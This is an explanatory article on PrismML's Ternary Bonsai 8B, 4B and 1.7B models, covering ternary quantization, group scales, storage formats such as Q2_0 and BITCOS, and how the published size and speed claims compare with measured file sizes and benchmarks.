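# Ternary Bonsai: PrismML's 1.58-bit language models

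## What PrismML released, and the background

Ternary Bonsai is a family of three language models that PrismML, a company in Pasadena, California, released on 16 April 2026. A language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another. It makes each prediction by multiplying its input by billions of learned numbers, called weights. PrismML labels the models 8B, 4B and 1.7B, after their approximate number of weights in billions. Most open models use 16 bits for each weight, enough for tens of thousands of different values. A weight in Ternary Bonsai can only be −s, 0 or +s, where s is a scale shared by a group of 128 neighbouring weights. Each model is a compressed version of one from Qwen3, a family that the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025.

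PrismML releases the weights under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone run the models, modify them and sell products that contain them. However, PrismML (2026) calls its architecture proprietary in its launch press release.

At launch, PrismML mentioned support only for Macs, iPhones and iPads, through MLX, Apple's machine learning library for its own chips. By September 2026, the company also offered all three models in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program that runs language models on many kinds of computer.

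### Weights, memory and quantization

A layer in a model receives a list of numbers that represents the text so far. It computes each output number by multiplying every input by a weight and adding up the products. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time, over billions or trillions of tokens, until the predictions are good. After that the weights no longer change, and they make up nearly all of the file a user downloads.

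Qwen3 8B has 8.2 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they take up 16.4 GB. During decoding, which means generating text one token at a time, a computer has to read all of these weights for every token, so they need to be in working memory. Reading them from storage would be too slow to be practical, since at 4 GB a second each token would take about four seconds.

A phone does not have that much working memory, and an app can use only part of it. 9to5Mac puts the share available to a model at about 6 GB on an iPhone with 12 GB. The model's weights share those 6 GB with its KV cache, the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, which grows as the text gets longer. A 16-bit 8B model is nearly three times too big. PrismML's *Announcing 1-bit Bonsai* says that such a model fits on no iPhone, and the arithmetic supports this. The model is also slightly too big for a laptop with 16 GB,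 even before counting the memory used by the operating system and a browser.

Quantization reduces the storage a model needs by limiting each weight to a few possible values. Suppose a weight is 0.0337 and the scale is 0.01. The quantized file stores the whole number 3, and the model computes with 3 × 0.01 = 0.03, which is off by 0.0037. With 4 bits, there are 16 possible whole numbers. Many weights share one scale, so the scales add little to the file size. An 8B model at 4 bits per weight takes a bit over 4 GB.

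PrismML mostly compares its models with 16-bit ones, but people have been running 4-bit conversions of 8B-class models on their own machines since 2023. A file of just over 4 GB fits in 6 GB of memory, so a recent iPhone could already run an 8B model before Bonsai, with little room left for anything else.

Storing weights in fewer bits makes the rounding errors larger, and the errors from billions of weights carry through dozens of layers. The damage is usually mild at 4 bits, but at 2 bits or fewer, simply rounding each weight to the nearest permitted value tends to make the model unusable. Post-training quantization converts a finished model using a small sample of text and little or no further training. Quantization-aware training uses rounded weights in the model's computations during training, so the model learns to work with them.

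### PrismML and 1-bit Bonsai

PrismML came out of research at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where its founder and chief executive, Babak Hassibi, is a professor. In the early 1990s, Hassibi and David Stork devised Optimal Brain Surgeon, a method for making neural networks smaller. It uses second derivatives of a network's error to choose which weights to remove and how to adjust the rest to compensate. Caltech owns the patents on the newer work and has granted PrismML an exclusive licence to commercialize them, according to Quartz's *PrismML says it compressed a 27-billion-parameter model from 54GB to under 4GB*.

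The company raised $16.25 million in March 2026. Quartz describes this as a seed round backed by Khosla Ventures, and The Next Web's *Apple is in talks with the startup shrinking a 27B AI model* gives the same sum. Rosenbush's Wall Street Journal report, *PrismML, which says its 1-bit LLM achieves radical compression without sacrificing performance*, also includes SAFEs in the total. Under these agreements, an investor pays now and receives shares later, usually at the next funding round.

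Cerberus Ventures is another backer. Google and Caltech provided grants of computing resources, according to PrismML's press releases, though the company's blog lists Google alongside the two investment firms as a founding supporter. In July 2026 Hassibi told CNBC that Apple and other companies were evaluating the technology, but no Apple investment has been announced. He called the discussions very early, The Next Web reported, and Apple did not comment.

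PrismML had introduced itself on 31 March 2026 with a different family, 1-bit Bonsai. These models also come in 8B, 4B and 1.7B sizes under Apache 2.0, but each weight is either −s or +s, with no zero. PrismML (2026) presented them as the world's first commercially viable 1-bit language models. It claimed that the 8B model was 14 times smaller than 16-bit models of its class, eight times faster and four to five times more energy-efficient, but competitive with them on benchmarks.

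PrismML's claim depends on the words "commercially viable". Researchers at Microsoft had already trained language models with two-valued weights in 2023, so PrismML must mean that nobody had built one good enough to sell products on. That is a judgement, and customers' response to the models will be better evidence for or against it than a press release.

For the same launch, PrismML simulated a long office job on a Mac with Apple's M4 Pro chip. The 1-bit 8B model and a 16-bit 8B model each had 50 tickets to summarize and assign. The 1-bit model finished all 50 in the time the 16-bit model took to finish six. That ratio, a little over eight, agrees with the claimed speed. The test measured only speed, since PrismML gave no score for how well either model summarized or assigned the tickets.

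The press release also includes praise from four people outside the company. Vinod Khosla and Amir Salek of Cerberus Ventures are investors. Bill Jia is a vice-president at Google, which had granted computing resources. PrismML mentions no such tie to the fourth, Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the software company Databricks and a professor at Berkeley.

### The claims for Ternary Bonsai

The ternary models followed sixteen days later. PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai* presents them as an addition to the 1-bit family and recommends the 1-bit models where the smallest possible size matters most. The ternary 8B model needs about 600 MB more memory than the 1-bit version and scores 5 points higher on PrismML's average of six benchmarks. All sizes below are PrismML's own figures.

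| Model | 16-bit model | Ternary Bonsai | 1-bit Bonsai |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 16.4 GB | 1.75 GB | 1.15 GB |
| 4B | 8 GB | 0.86 GB | 0.5 GB |
| 1.7B | 3.4 GB | 0.37 GB | 0.24 GB |

The sizes in the first column are 9.2 to 9.4 times those in the second, a factor the company rounds to nine. The ternary sizes are theoretical. They assume that software can store each three-valued weight in 1.58 bits, the mathematical minimum when all three values are equally common, plus a small allowance for the scales. The files people download are larger, so the reduction on disk is closer to 7.5 times.

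On the iPhone with 6 GB to spare, the memory saving lets the 8B and 4B models fit, which they do not at 16 bits. The 1.7B model fits either way, so for that model the benefits are faster speed, lower energy use and more memory left for other things.

PrismML emphasizes that it converted the whole network: the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers; the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another; the MLP layers, which process each token's numbers separately; and the LM head, which turns the final numbers into a prediction. PrismML writes, "There are no higher-precision escape hatches." Makers of low-bit models often leave the embeddings and the LM head at higher precision. In Qwen3 8B, those two parts hold about 1.2 billion of the 8.2 billion weights. At 16 bits, they alone would take up roughly 2.5 GB, more than PrismML's figure for the entire ternary model.

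PrismML claims that all three models outperform most leading 16-bit models with a similar number of weights. Among the models it chose to compare with Ternary Bonsai 8B, only Qwen3 8B scored higher. PrismML made Ternary Bonsai 8B by compressing Qwen3 8B, so this result is roughly what one should expect. The gap between the two models is more informative than the ranking, which partly reflects how good Qwen3 8B already was.

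The speed claims are for Apple devices. PrismML reports 82 tokens a second for the ternary 8B model on an M4 Pro, about five times the speed of a 16-bit 8B model, and 27 on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. It also reports three to four times better energy efficiency than at 16 bits. Two weeks earlier, it had reported higher speeds for its 1-bit 8B model on the same two devices, 131 and about 44 tokens a second. The announcement mentions that the ternary model is 600 MB larger than the 1-bit model and scores 5 points higher on benchmarks, but by these figures it is also more than a third slower.

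### Ternary models before Bonsai

Three-valued weights are older than today's language models. Fengfu Li, Bo Zhang and Bin Liu proposed them for image recognition in *Ternary Weight Networks* (2016). They looked for the ternary weights and single scale that would best approximate the original weights. Their approximate solution sets a weight to zero if its absolute value is below about 0.7 times the layer's average absolute value. The remaining weights keep only their signs, and the scale is the average of their original absolute values. The rule was applied during training, an early case of quantization-aware training, and the networks came closer to full-precision accuracy than networks with two-valued weights did.

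Microsoft researchers brought the idea to large language models. Their first attempt, BitNet, in 2023, used only −1 and +1. In February 2024 Shuming Ma, Hongyu Wang and colleagues added the zero in *The Era of 1-bit LLMs* and called the new version BitNet b1.58, after the 1.58 bits that three values require. A zero weight lets the model ignore an input, which two-valued weights can't do. The quantization rule, even shorter than the one from 2016, divides each weight by the average size of the weights and rounds the result to the nearest of −1, 0 and +1.

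To test it, the Microsoft group trained ternary and 16-bit models of the same sizes on the same 100 billion tokens. They compared the models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. At 700 million weights, the ternary model was somewhat worse. At 3 billion, it had caught up, with a perplexity of 9.91 against the 16-bit model's 10.04, while using about 3.5 times less memory. This result made people take ternary language models seriously. The test had an obvious limitation, though, because commercial models were by then trained on trillions of tokens, and a model that has learned more may be harmed more by coarse weights.

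Microsoft released the group's next model, BitNet b1.58 2B4T, in April 2025. It has about 2 billion weights and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, forty times as many as the previous model. In the developers' own benchmark tests, it scored close to the best open 16-bit models of similar size. They report that it uses 0.4 GB of memory, but that figure excludes the embeddings, so it is not directly comparable with the sizes PrismML gives for whole models.

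The BitNet b1.58 models were trained with ternary weights from the start. They are good evidence that a ternary network can be a capable language model, but weaker evidence that a finished 16-bit model can be converted to three-valued weights, which is what PrismML set out to do with Qwen3. A network trained with ternary weights can adapt to them during training, whereas Qwen3 was trained without that constraint.

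Names in this field are easy to confuse. The title of Microsoft's 2024 paper uses "1-bit" for models with three-valued weights, and the download link in PrismML's April press release reads "1-bit Ternary Bonsai". On PrismML's website, the menu entry "Bonsai 8B" leads to the ternary model, but the download named Bonsai-8B is the 1-bit model.

Another start-up, DeepGrove, released an unrelated ternary language model, also called Bonsai, in March 2025, more than a year before PrismML's. It has about 500 million weights, and DeepGrove trained it as a ternary model from scratch on fewer than 5 billion tokens. Benchmark results for a ternary model called "Bonsai" could refer to either company's model, but the size and date can help identify which one.

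## How three values can stand in for a 16-bit weight

Each weight in Ternary Bonsai is the product of two numbers. One is a digit, −1, 0 or +1, that belongs to that weight alone. The other is the group scale. The download page for the 8B model, PrismML's *Ternary-Bonsai-8B-gguf*, gives the formula:

w_i = s_g · t_i, with t_i in {−1, 0, +1}

Here t_i is the digit of weight i, and s_g is the 16-bit scale of its group, g. The 8B model has 8.19 billion digits and, at 128 weights per group, about 64 million scales. The weights in a group can take only three different values, but the scales vary from group to group, so the whole model can contain tens of thousands of different values.

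The formula also allows simpler arithmetic. For each group of 128 weights, a layer can add the inputs whose digit is +1, subtract those whose digit is −1, ignore the rest, and multiply the total by the scale. This takes one multiplication instead of 128. Not all software does this. In *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026) describe two programs they wrote at Intel. The one for desktop and laptop processors applies the scale once per group, but the one for server processors converts the digits back to 16-bit weights and multiplies as usual.

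### Where 1.58 and 1.71 bits come from

One bit can distinguish two values and two bits can distinguish four, so a ternary digit, which has three, needs between one and two bits. Storing several digits together makes it possible to use a fractional number of bits per digit. Five digits have 3^5 = 243 possible combinations, and eight bits have 2^8 = 256, so five digits fit in eight bits, at 1.6 bits each. In general, n digits have 3^n combinations and need n × log2 3 bits, rounded up to a whole number. As n grows, the rounding adds less per digit, and the average approaches log2 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, which PrismML shortens to 1.58.

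Each 16-bit scale is shared by 128 weights, so the scales add 16/128 = 0.125 bits per weight and bring the theoretical total to 1.71 bits. For 8.19 billion weights, that makes 14 billion bits, or 1.75 GB, the size PrismML gives for the 8B model. The scales account for about 0.13 GB of it.

The minimum is below 1.585 bits per weight if one value is more common than the others, because a file can then use a shorter code for that value. Georganas and colleagues counted the zeros in 29 ternary models and found that 38% of the weights in Ternary Bonsai 8B are zero, rather than a third. If the remaining weights divide evenly between −1 and +1, the minimum falls only to about 1.577 bits, so 1.585 is a good approximation for Bonsai.

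### Rounding eight weights

Suppose a group has only eight weights, with the made-up values in the first row below. Under the rule from *Ternary Weight Networks*, the threshold is 0.7 times their average absolute value of 0.03, or 0.021. Four weights exceed it in absolute value: 0.04, 0.06, −0.05 and 0.03. These keep their signs, the other four become zero, and the scale is 0.045, the average absolute value of the four that remain.

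| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Digit | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Ternary weight | 0.045 | 0 | 0.045 | −0.045 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0 |
| Error | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.015 | 0.005 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.015 | 0.02 |

The squared errors add up to 0.0015, about 16% of the sum of the squared original weights (0.0096). No other threshold and scale would give these eight weights a smaller total squared error.

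BitNet b1.58 and several later models use a rule that *CAT-Q* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls absmean. Here it gives a scale of 0.03, the average absolute value of all eight weights, and a threshold of 0.015. Six of the weights now keep their signs, and the squared error rises to 19%. The scale is too small for the largest weights, so 0.06 becomes 0.03.

### What the zero adds

1-bit Bonsai has no zero, so every weight has to become −s or +s. The best scale for the eight weights is then 0.03, and the squared error is 25%. Much of the error comes from the small weights. A weight of 0.01 has almost no effect in the original model, but it now counts as much as a weight of 0.06.

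Small weights are common in real models. According to *PolarQuant* (Vicentino, 2026), a histogram of a language model's weights looks close to a normal distribution, or bell curve. If that distribution is centred on zero, about 38% of the weights lie within half a standard deviation (σ) of zero. With only two values available, −0.80σ and +0.80σ give the lowest average squared error, but all those small weights have to move out to one or the other. The error is still about 36% of the weights' variance (1 − 2/π).

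Adding zero as a third value lets the small weights round to zero. The scale then no longer has to suit them, so it can rise to 1.22σ, which fits the large weights better. Together these changes reduce the error to 19%.

The table compares two, three, four and eight permitted values for normally distributed weights. The 36% error is a calculation, and the other errors come from *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026). All sizes are theoretical and include one 16-bit scale per 128 weights.

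| Permitted values | Bits per weight | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| −s, +s | 1.125 | 36% |
| −s, 0, +s | 1.71 | 19% |
| −2s, −s, 0, +s | 2.125 | 15% |
| −4s to +3s in steps of s | 3.125 | 4% |

Going from two values to three adds 0.585 bits per weight and almost halves the error. Going from three to four adds another 0.415 bits but removes only about a fifth of the remaining error, partly because a weight can be −2s but not +2s. Four freely placed values would do better. *Joint Quantizer Optimization based on Neural Quantizer for Sum-Product Decoder* (2018) gives the best positions as ±0.45σ and ±1.51σ, with an error of 12%. But these are not whole-number multiples of one scale, and none is zero.

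PrismML makes the same case for including zero on the download page for its later 27B model, *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, which calls the three values "a more expressive weight alphabet" than two. The ternary 8B model also beats the 1-bit one on benchmarks, which suggests that the zero helps, though the size of that lead can't be predicted from rounding error alone.

A squared error of 19% is still large. Taking the square root, a typical rounding error is 44% as big as a typical weight. A layer adds up thousands of products, but if its inputs are unrelated to one another and about equally variable, the squared error in its output is also 19%, because the output and its error grow at the same rate. Qwen3 8B has 36 blocks of such layers, one after another. A model that simply rounded its weights this way would perform badly, which is why choosing the digits and scales usually involves some form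 of training.

The error in the weights is also an imperfect guide to how well the model works, because the digits and scales that best reproduce the weights don't necessarily best reproduce the model's behaviour. Sukthanker and Cameron compressed Qwen3 1.7B with a mix of three, four and eight values per weight. They then kept the stored whole numbers fixed and trained the scales, together with the small set of normalization weights, to bring the model's predictions closer to the original's. Perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles fell from 46.9 to 19.5, compared with 16.7 for the 16-bit model. The squared error in the weights stayed at about 39%, although scales chosen to fit the weights would have lowered it to 28%.

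### Why 128 weights share a scale

Digits alone could not represent weights like those in the example, since 0.04 would have to become either 0 or 1. A separate 16-bit scale for each weight would solve this but take up as much space as the original weight. Sharing one scale among several weights reduces the storage needed per weight.

A shared scale can work poorly when some weights in a group are much larger than others. If the group in the example also held eight weights a tenth the size of the first eight, the best shared scale would still be 0.045. All eight new weights would become zero, and the model would lose their contribution. A separate scale of 0.0045 would approximate them as accurately as 0.045 approximates the first eight. *Ternary Neural Networks with Fine-Grained Quantization* (2017) argues for small groups partly on the grounds that weights that detect different kinds of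 feature may be distributed differently, so a single threshold and scale will approximate many of them poorly.

Giving each group of weights its own scale helps because real weights vary in size from one part of a model to another. *RoleQ* (2026), a study of converting Qwen3 and Llama models to ternary weights, found that adding a scale for every 128 weights improved the results. If all the weights came from the same normal distribution, group scales would hardly matter. A single scale for all of them would give a calculated error of 19.0%, and the best scale for each group of 128 would reduce it only to 18.7%, according to Sukthanker and Cameron's figures.

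Halving the group size doubles the storage the scales need. For the 8B model, going from groups of 128 weights to groups of 64 would raise the theoretical size from 1.75 to 1.88 GB, and groups of 32 would raise it to 2.13 GB. Groups of 256 would save only 0.06 GB. Among the seven ternary model families that Georganas and colleagues measured, scales add about 0.125 bits per weight in Bonsai and in CAT-Q, another set of compressed Qwen3 models, but less than 0.03 in the other five.

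The group size is hard to increase after training because neighbouring groups generally have different scales, so merging them would change the weights. llama.cpp's standard ternary formats use groups of 256, and PrismML's *Formats & Runtime Support* explains that Bonsai does not fit them because PrismML trained it with groups of 128. Splitting a group does not change the weights, because both halves can keep the same scale. PrismML did this for a version of the 27B model with groups of 64, which made the file larger.

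### Which parts of the model are ternary

As PrismML's phrase "no higher-precision escape hatches" suggests, Bonsai's embeddings and LM head are ternary too. *Ternary Mamba* (2026) uses ternary digits and groups of 128 weights much like Bonsai's, but only for 85.7% of its weights. Its embeddings, LM head and some smaller parts stay at 16 bits. That works out to an average of about 3.75 bits per weight, more than twice Bonsai's theoretical figure.

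The embeddings and the LM head are large because they cover the entire vocabulary. Qwen3 8B has 151,936 tokens in its vocabulary and 4,096 embedding weights for each, or 622 million in total. The LM head has just as many. Keeping both at 16 bits would increase the 8B model's theoretical size from 1.75 GB to about 4 GB. That is about the size of an ordinary 4-bit conversion, so the model would lose most of the benefit of ternary weights.

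In the smaller models, the embeddings and the LM head share one set of weights, but leaving it at 16 bits would still take up a lot of space. The 4B model's shared set has about 0.4 billion weights, which would take up 0.8 GB at 16 bits, nearly as much as PrismML's 0.86 GB for the complete ternary model. In the 1.7B model, the shared set would take up 0.62 GB, while the complete ternary model takes up 0.37 GB.

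The problem was known before Bonsai. According to the notes accompanying the addition of ternary formats to llama.cpp, reproduced on the code-review site SemanticDiff, the embeddings and output weights stay at 16 bits unless the user converts them separately. At 16 bits, they account for most of the file.

Compressing the embeddings and LM head need not reduce accuracy much. Sukthanker and Cameron made versions of Qwen3 with these parts either kept at 16 bits or limited to four possible values per weight. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, the 1.7B model scored 47.5 with the 16-bit parts and 46.7 with the compressed ones, while a 14B model scored 92.8 and 92.7. The compressed 1.7B version had an extra round of training, and four values are easier to work with than three. Still, the result makes it plausible that PrismML could convert the whole network without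 a large additional loss of accuracy.

Some parts of Bonsai remain at higher precision. The scales are 16-bit numbers, and PrismML's page for the 27B model also lists the normalization weights as higher precision. These weights help keep the values in the network within a steady range. The 8B page does not list normalization among the ternary parts, so the same is probably true of that model. Qwen3 8B has about 308,000 normalization weights, roughly one in every 27,000 weights. At 16 bits they take up 0.6 MB, too little to undermine PrismML's claim.

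The activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next, are not ternary either. Georganas and colleagues' software uses 16-bit activations on server processors and 8-bit activations on desktop and laptop processors. The computer calculates activations as it processes text, so they don't add to the download size.

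## How the weights are stored, and the real file size

The downloadable Ternary Bonsai 8B file is 2.18 GB, but PrismML's announcement gives the model's size as 1.75 GB. The smaller figure is theoretical, calculated by multiplying 8.19 billion weights by 1.71 bits. The downloadable file uses two full bits to store each ternary digit.

PrismML calls this format Q2_0. Each block holds 128 weights and their scale. The weights take up 2 bits each, or 32 bytes in total, and the scale takes up another 2 bytes. That makes 34 bytes per block, or 2.125 bits per weight, so 8.19 billion weights take up 2.18 GB. The 16-bit version takes up 16.38 GB, so the Q2_0 file is 7.5 times smaller, rather than nine times.

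The smaller models have the same gap, according to PrismML's *Ternary-Bonsai-4B-gguf* and *Ternary-Bonsai-1.7B-gguf*. The table also includes the files for MLX, Apple's library. Their sizes come from PrismML's *Bonsai 8B* and *Ternary Bonsai 4B mlx 2bit*, except for the 1.7B size, which is calculated.

| Model | 16-bit size | Theoretical ternary size | GGUF file (Q2_0) | MLX file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
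| 8B | 16.38 GB | 1.75 GB | 2.18 GB | 2.30 GB |
| 4B | 8.04 GB | 0.86 GB | 1.07 GB | 1.13 GB |
| 1.7B | 3.44 GB | 0.37 GB | 0.46 GB | 0.48 GB |

The MLX files are slightly larger because MLX's standard format stores two 16-bit numbers per group, a scale and an offset, which brings the total to 2.25 bits per weight. A ternary model doesn't need a separate offset, since it can equal −s, but the format includes one.

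1-bit Bonsai files are almost the same size in practice as in theory, because a digit with two possible values fits exactly into one bit. PrismML announced the 1-bit 8B model at 1.15 GB, and its GGUF file is 1.16 GB. The ternary 8B file is therefore about 1 GB larger than the 1-bit file, although the announced sizes differ by only 600 MB. The ternary model scores 5 points higher on benchmarks but takes nearly twice the storage.

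Comparisons with other companies' models can also mislead if one size is theoretical and the other is not. On its page for the later 27B model, PrismML criticizes the "2-bit" label on a competing version of the same original model, which averages 2.8 bits per weight and takes up 9.4 GB. PrismML describes Ternary Bonsai 27B as less than two-thirds of that size. That is true of the theoretical size, 5.9 GB, but the actual file is 7.17 GB, about three-quarters as big. The page lists both sizes. Mozilla.ai's release notes for a program that runs the model, *llamafile v0.10.5*, give its size as "around 6GB on disk", which is the theoretical size.

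Units cause some smaller discrepancies. The 4B file is 1,020 MiB, or 1.07 GB, since a MiB is 1,048,576 bytes. PrismML's benchmark table for that model lists 1.02 GB, apparently because someone read MiB as MB. The same page lists the reduction as 7.3 times, but the file sizes on it give 7.5. Windows also measures files in binary units but labels them GB, so it shows the 8B file as 2.03 GB.

### Ten weights packed three ways

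Packing the digits more tightly would close most of the gap between 1.75 and 2.18 GB without changing the weights, though it would change the work needed to read the file. Adding two digits to the eight from the rounding example gives +1, 0, +1, −1, 0, 0, +1, 0, −1, +1.

Q2_0 adds 1 to each digit and writes the result in two bits. −1 becomes 00, 0 becomes 01 and +1 becomes 10, so the ten digits take up 20 bits. To recover a weight, a program subtracts 1 from the code and multiplies the result by the scale. The fourth code, 11, would mean twice the scale, but PrismML reserves it for future use and no Ternary Bonsai weight has it. A fourth value would therefore take up no extra space.

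A tighter packing puts five digits in one byte by treating their codes as a number in base 3. The first five codes, 2, 1, 2, 0 and 1, give 2 × 81 + 1 × 27 + 2 × 9 + 0 × 3 + 1 = 208. The other five give 146. Each number takes up one byte, so the ten digits need 16 bits.

Reading the codes back takes more arithmetic. Dividing 208 by 81 gives the first code, 2, with a remainder of 46. Dividing 46 by 27 gives the second code, 1, and so on. Division is slow on most processors. To avoid it, llama.cpp developer compilade's 2024 change, *ggml-quants : ternary packing for TriLMs and BitNet b1.58*, stores each number in a scaled form, so the codes can be extracted with multiplication.

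Because 128 is not a multiple of five, the last of the 26 bytes in a 128-weight block holds only three digits. The block uses 1.625 bits per weight, or 1.75 with the scale. The 8B model would take up 1.79 GB in this packing, only 0.04 GB more than the theoretical size.

Georganas and colleagues at Intel proposed another layout, BITCOS, in September 2026. It stores a bitmap with a 1 for every nonzero weight and a 0 for every zero, followed by one sign bit for each nonzero weight. If z is the zero density, the share of weights that are zero, each weight uses 1 bit in the bitmap and, on average, 1 − z sign bits, or 2 − z bits altogether. Four of the ten weights in the example are zero, so BITCOS uses 1.6 bits per weight, or 16 bits in total.

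| Packing | Stored bits | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Q2_0 | 10 01 10 00 01 01 10 01 00 10 | 20 |
| Five per byte | 11010000 10010010 | 16 |
| BITCOS | 1011001011 001010 | 16 |

To find a weight's sign in BITCOS, a program counts the ones before that weight in the bitmap. The ninth weight has four ones before it, so its sign is the fifth sign bit. That bit is 1, so the weight is negative.

All three packings are lossless. PrismML tested Q2_0 on the 1.7B model by comparing it with a 16-bit copy of the same ternary weights on about 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Both versions always picked the same most likely next token, and the average difference between their predictions was zero to six decimal places. PrismML also lists a perplexity ratio of 1.0048 between them, which does not fit the other two results, and its page does not explain the discrepancy.

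### How many of Bonsai's weights are zero

BITCOS is smaller than five-per-byte packing when 2 − z is less than 1.625, or when more than 37.5% of the weights are zero. In the 29 models that Georganas and colleagues measured, the share of zeros ranged from 29.7% to 51.5%, and 26 models were above the threshold. The sizes below are in bits per weight and include the scales.

| Model | Zero density | Q2_0 | Five per byte | BITCOS |
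|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonsai 1.7B | 39.9% | 2.125 | 1.750 | 1.726 |
| Bonsai 4B | 37.7% | 2.125 | 1.750 | 1.748 |
| Bonsai 8B | 38.3% | 2.125 | 1.750 | 1.743 |
| Bonsai 27B | 29.7% | 2.125 | 1.750 | 1.828 |

BITCOS would shrink the Q2_0 files of the three April models by 18 to 19%, taking the 8B model from 2.18 to 1.78 GB. Compared with five-per-byte packing, however, it saves very little. The 4B model is so close to the threshold that the difference is about 1 MB in an 880 MB file. The 27B model has the fewest zeros of all 29, and its file would be larger with BITCOS than with five-per-byte packing.

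The share of zeros depends on both the original model and how it was converted. CAT-Q's ternary version of Qwen3 8B has 46.7% zeros, compared with 38.3% in Bonsai's. For Qwen3 1.7B, the figures are 51.5% and 39.9%.

BITCOS gets below the "1.58-bit barrier" in the paper's title only when more than 41.5% of the weights are zero. Not counting the storage for scales, it does so for eight of the 29 models, none of them from PrismML.

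Files can be smaller if training puts the zeros in a regular pattern. Georganas and colleagues describe one such method, Sherry, which requires exactly one zero in every group of four weights. The zero can be in any of four positions, and the other three weights have eight possible combinations of signs, which gives 32 patterns. Each group therefore fits in five bits, or 1.25 bits per weight. Sherry has to impose this pattern during training, whereas BITCOS can repack a finished model without changing it.

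### When a smaller packing is faster

Reading fewer bytes for each token should make decoding faster, but the processor also has to unpack the weights. If unpacking takes longer than reading, a smaller file won't speed up decoding.

The Intel researchers tested this with seven ternary models on five platforms, generating 256 tokens for a single user. They compared BITCOS with their own earlier 2-bit software, which uses the same number of bits per weight as Q2_0.

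| Intel hardware | Measured memory speed | BITCOS speed relative to 2-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Xeon 8592+, 64-core server processor | 245 GB/s | 1.10 to 1.18 times |
| Core Ultra 9 285K, 24-core desktop processor | 98 GB/s | 1.02 to 1.15 times |
| Core Ultra 7 258V, 8-core laptop processor | 108 GB/s | slower on every model |
| Arc 140V, the GPU built into that laptop chip | 108 GB/s | 1.09 to 1.22 times |
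| Arc Pro B70, a separate graphics card | 500 GB/s | 1.02 to 1.27 times |

The laptop processor has the same two types of core as the desktop one, but only eight cores in total and slightly faster memory. Its memory can deliver 3.2 to 3.7 bytes to each core per clock cycle, while a core can unpack only 0.9 to 1.4 bytes of BITCOS data in that time. In a test on one large matrix with 40% of its weights at zero, BITCOS read 28.9 GB a second and the 2-bit software read 74.7 GB. BITCOS had less data to read but still took about twice as long.

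On the server chip, memory is the bottleneck because it delivers 1.3 bytes per core per cycle, while a core can unpack 1.5. The server chip also has instructions that use the bitmap directly to select weights. The desktop and laptop chips lack these instructions, so they first have to expand every bit into a byte.

The laptop's GPU did benefit from BITCOS, although it shares memory with the processor, so the best packing can differ even between two parts of one chip. The GPU unpacks four weights at a time with a 256-entry lookup table, using four bits from the bitmap and the next four sign bits.

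On both GPUs, BITCOS sped up whole models more than in the single-matrix tests, where it was at most 1.14 times as fast. This is surprising, since a whole model also does work that packing cannot speed up. The models' matrices have different shapes from the test matrix, which may be part of the reason.

The study also ran the Bonsai models in PrismML's modified copy (fork) of llama.cpp, using Q2_0 and llama.cpp's own five-per-byte format, TQ1_0. TQ1_0 was about 1.7 times as fast as Q2_0 on the desktop processor and 1.9 to 2.4 times as fast on the laptop processor. On the server, the two were within 4% of each other. TQ1_0 needs 1.6875 bits per weight, including scales, so its smaller size could explain a speed-up of at most 1.26 times.

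Most of the difference on the desktop and laptop processors must therefore come from the software. According to PrismML's documentation from mid-2026, a version of Q2_0 optimized for x86 processors, the type Intel makes, was not yet available. Intel's 2-bit software reads more data than TQ1_0 does, yet it was up to 1.78 times as fast.

On the graphics card, too, Intel's 2-bit software was faster than PrismML's fork, by a factor of 1.46 to 2.12 with the same number of bits per weight. BITCOS added much less on top of that. On the laptop's GPU, PrismML's Q2_0 was already within 5% of Intel's 2-bit software. Better software for the current files would help Bonsai users with the desktop processor or the graphics card more than a new packing would.

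Intel ran these tests with its own software and hardware, so they don't cover Apple or NVIDIA chips. The TQ1_0 results are useful only as a guide to speed, because Bonsai's groups of 128 weights don't fit that format.

PrismML has since found a similar trade-off on other hardware. For Bonsai 2, a later generation, it offers a compact packing called PTQ1_0 and a 2-bit one called PQ2_0. PTQ1_0 has the smallest files and generates text faster on some NVIDIA GPUs. PQ2_0 is easier to unpack, processes prompts faster everywhere, and is the default download in PrismML's demo.

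### Which programs can run the files

To get the full benefit of a format, a program needs kernels for it, which are low-level routines that multiply by the packed weights directly. PrismML warns that a program without them either rejects the file or expands the weights and loses the speed and memory advantage.

The ternary MLX files work with Apple's standard version of MLX because it already supported 2-bit weights. PrismML needed its own fork for the 1-bit models.

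By contrast, the official version of llama.cpp could run the 1-bit models by mid-2026, but the ternary files still needed PrismML's fork. Popular programs that include their own copy of llama.cpp, such as Ollama, could not run the ternary files either.

The official llama.cpp has since added its own Q2_0 format, which uses blocks of 64 weights instead of 128. Each block is 18 bytes, or 2.25 bits per weight. PrismML's 7.59 GB version of the 27B model, which uses groups of 64, matches this format. In October 2026, llama.cpp's developers added support for Bonsai 2. According to PrismML, official builds from b11555 onward can run its Q2_0 files, while older builds load them but produce gibberish. PTQ1_0 is still under review, and PQ2_0 works only in PrismML's builds.

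These changes do not automatically make the April models compatible. Their GGUF files are also labelled Q2_0 but have 128 weights per block, and their download pages direct users to PrismML's fork. The pages list no version with 64 weights per block. By calculation, such a file would be 2.30 GB for the 8B model.

The 8B download page also offers a 16.38 GB copy of the ternary weights, stored at 16 bits each for comparison and conversion. The ready-made commands at the top of the page for llama.cpp, Ollama and several other programs download this copy, so anyone who uses them gets a ternary model without the smaller file size.

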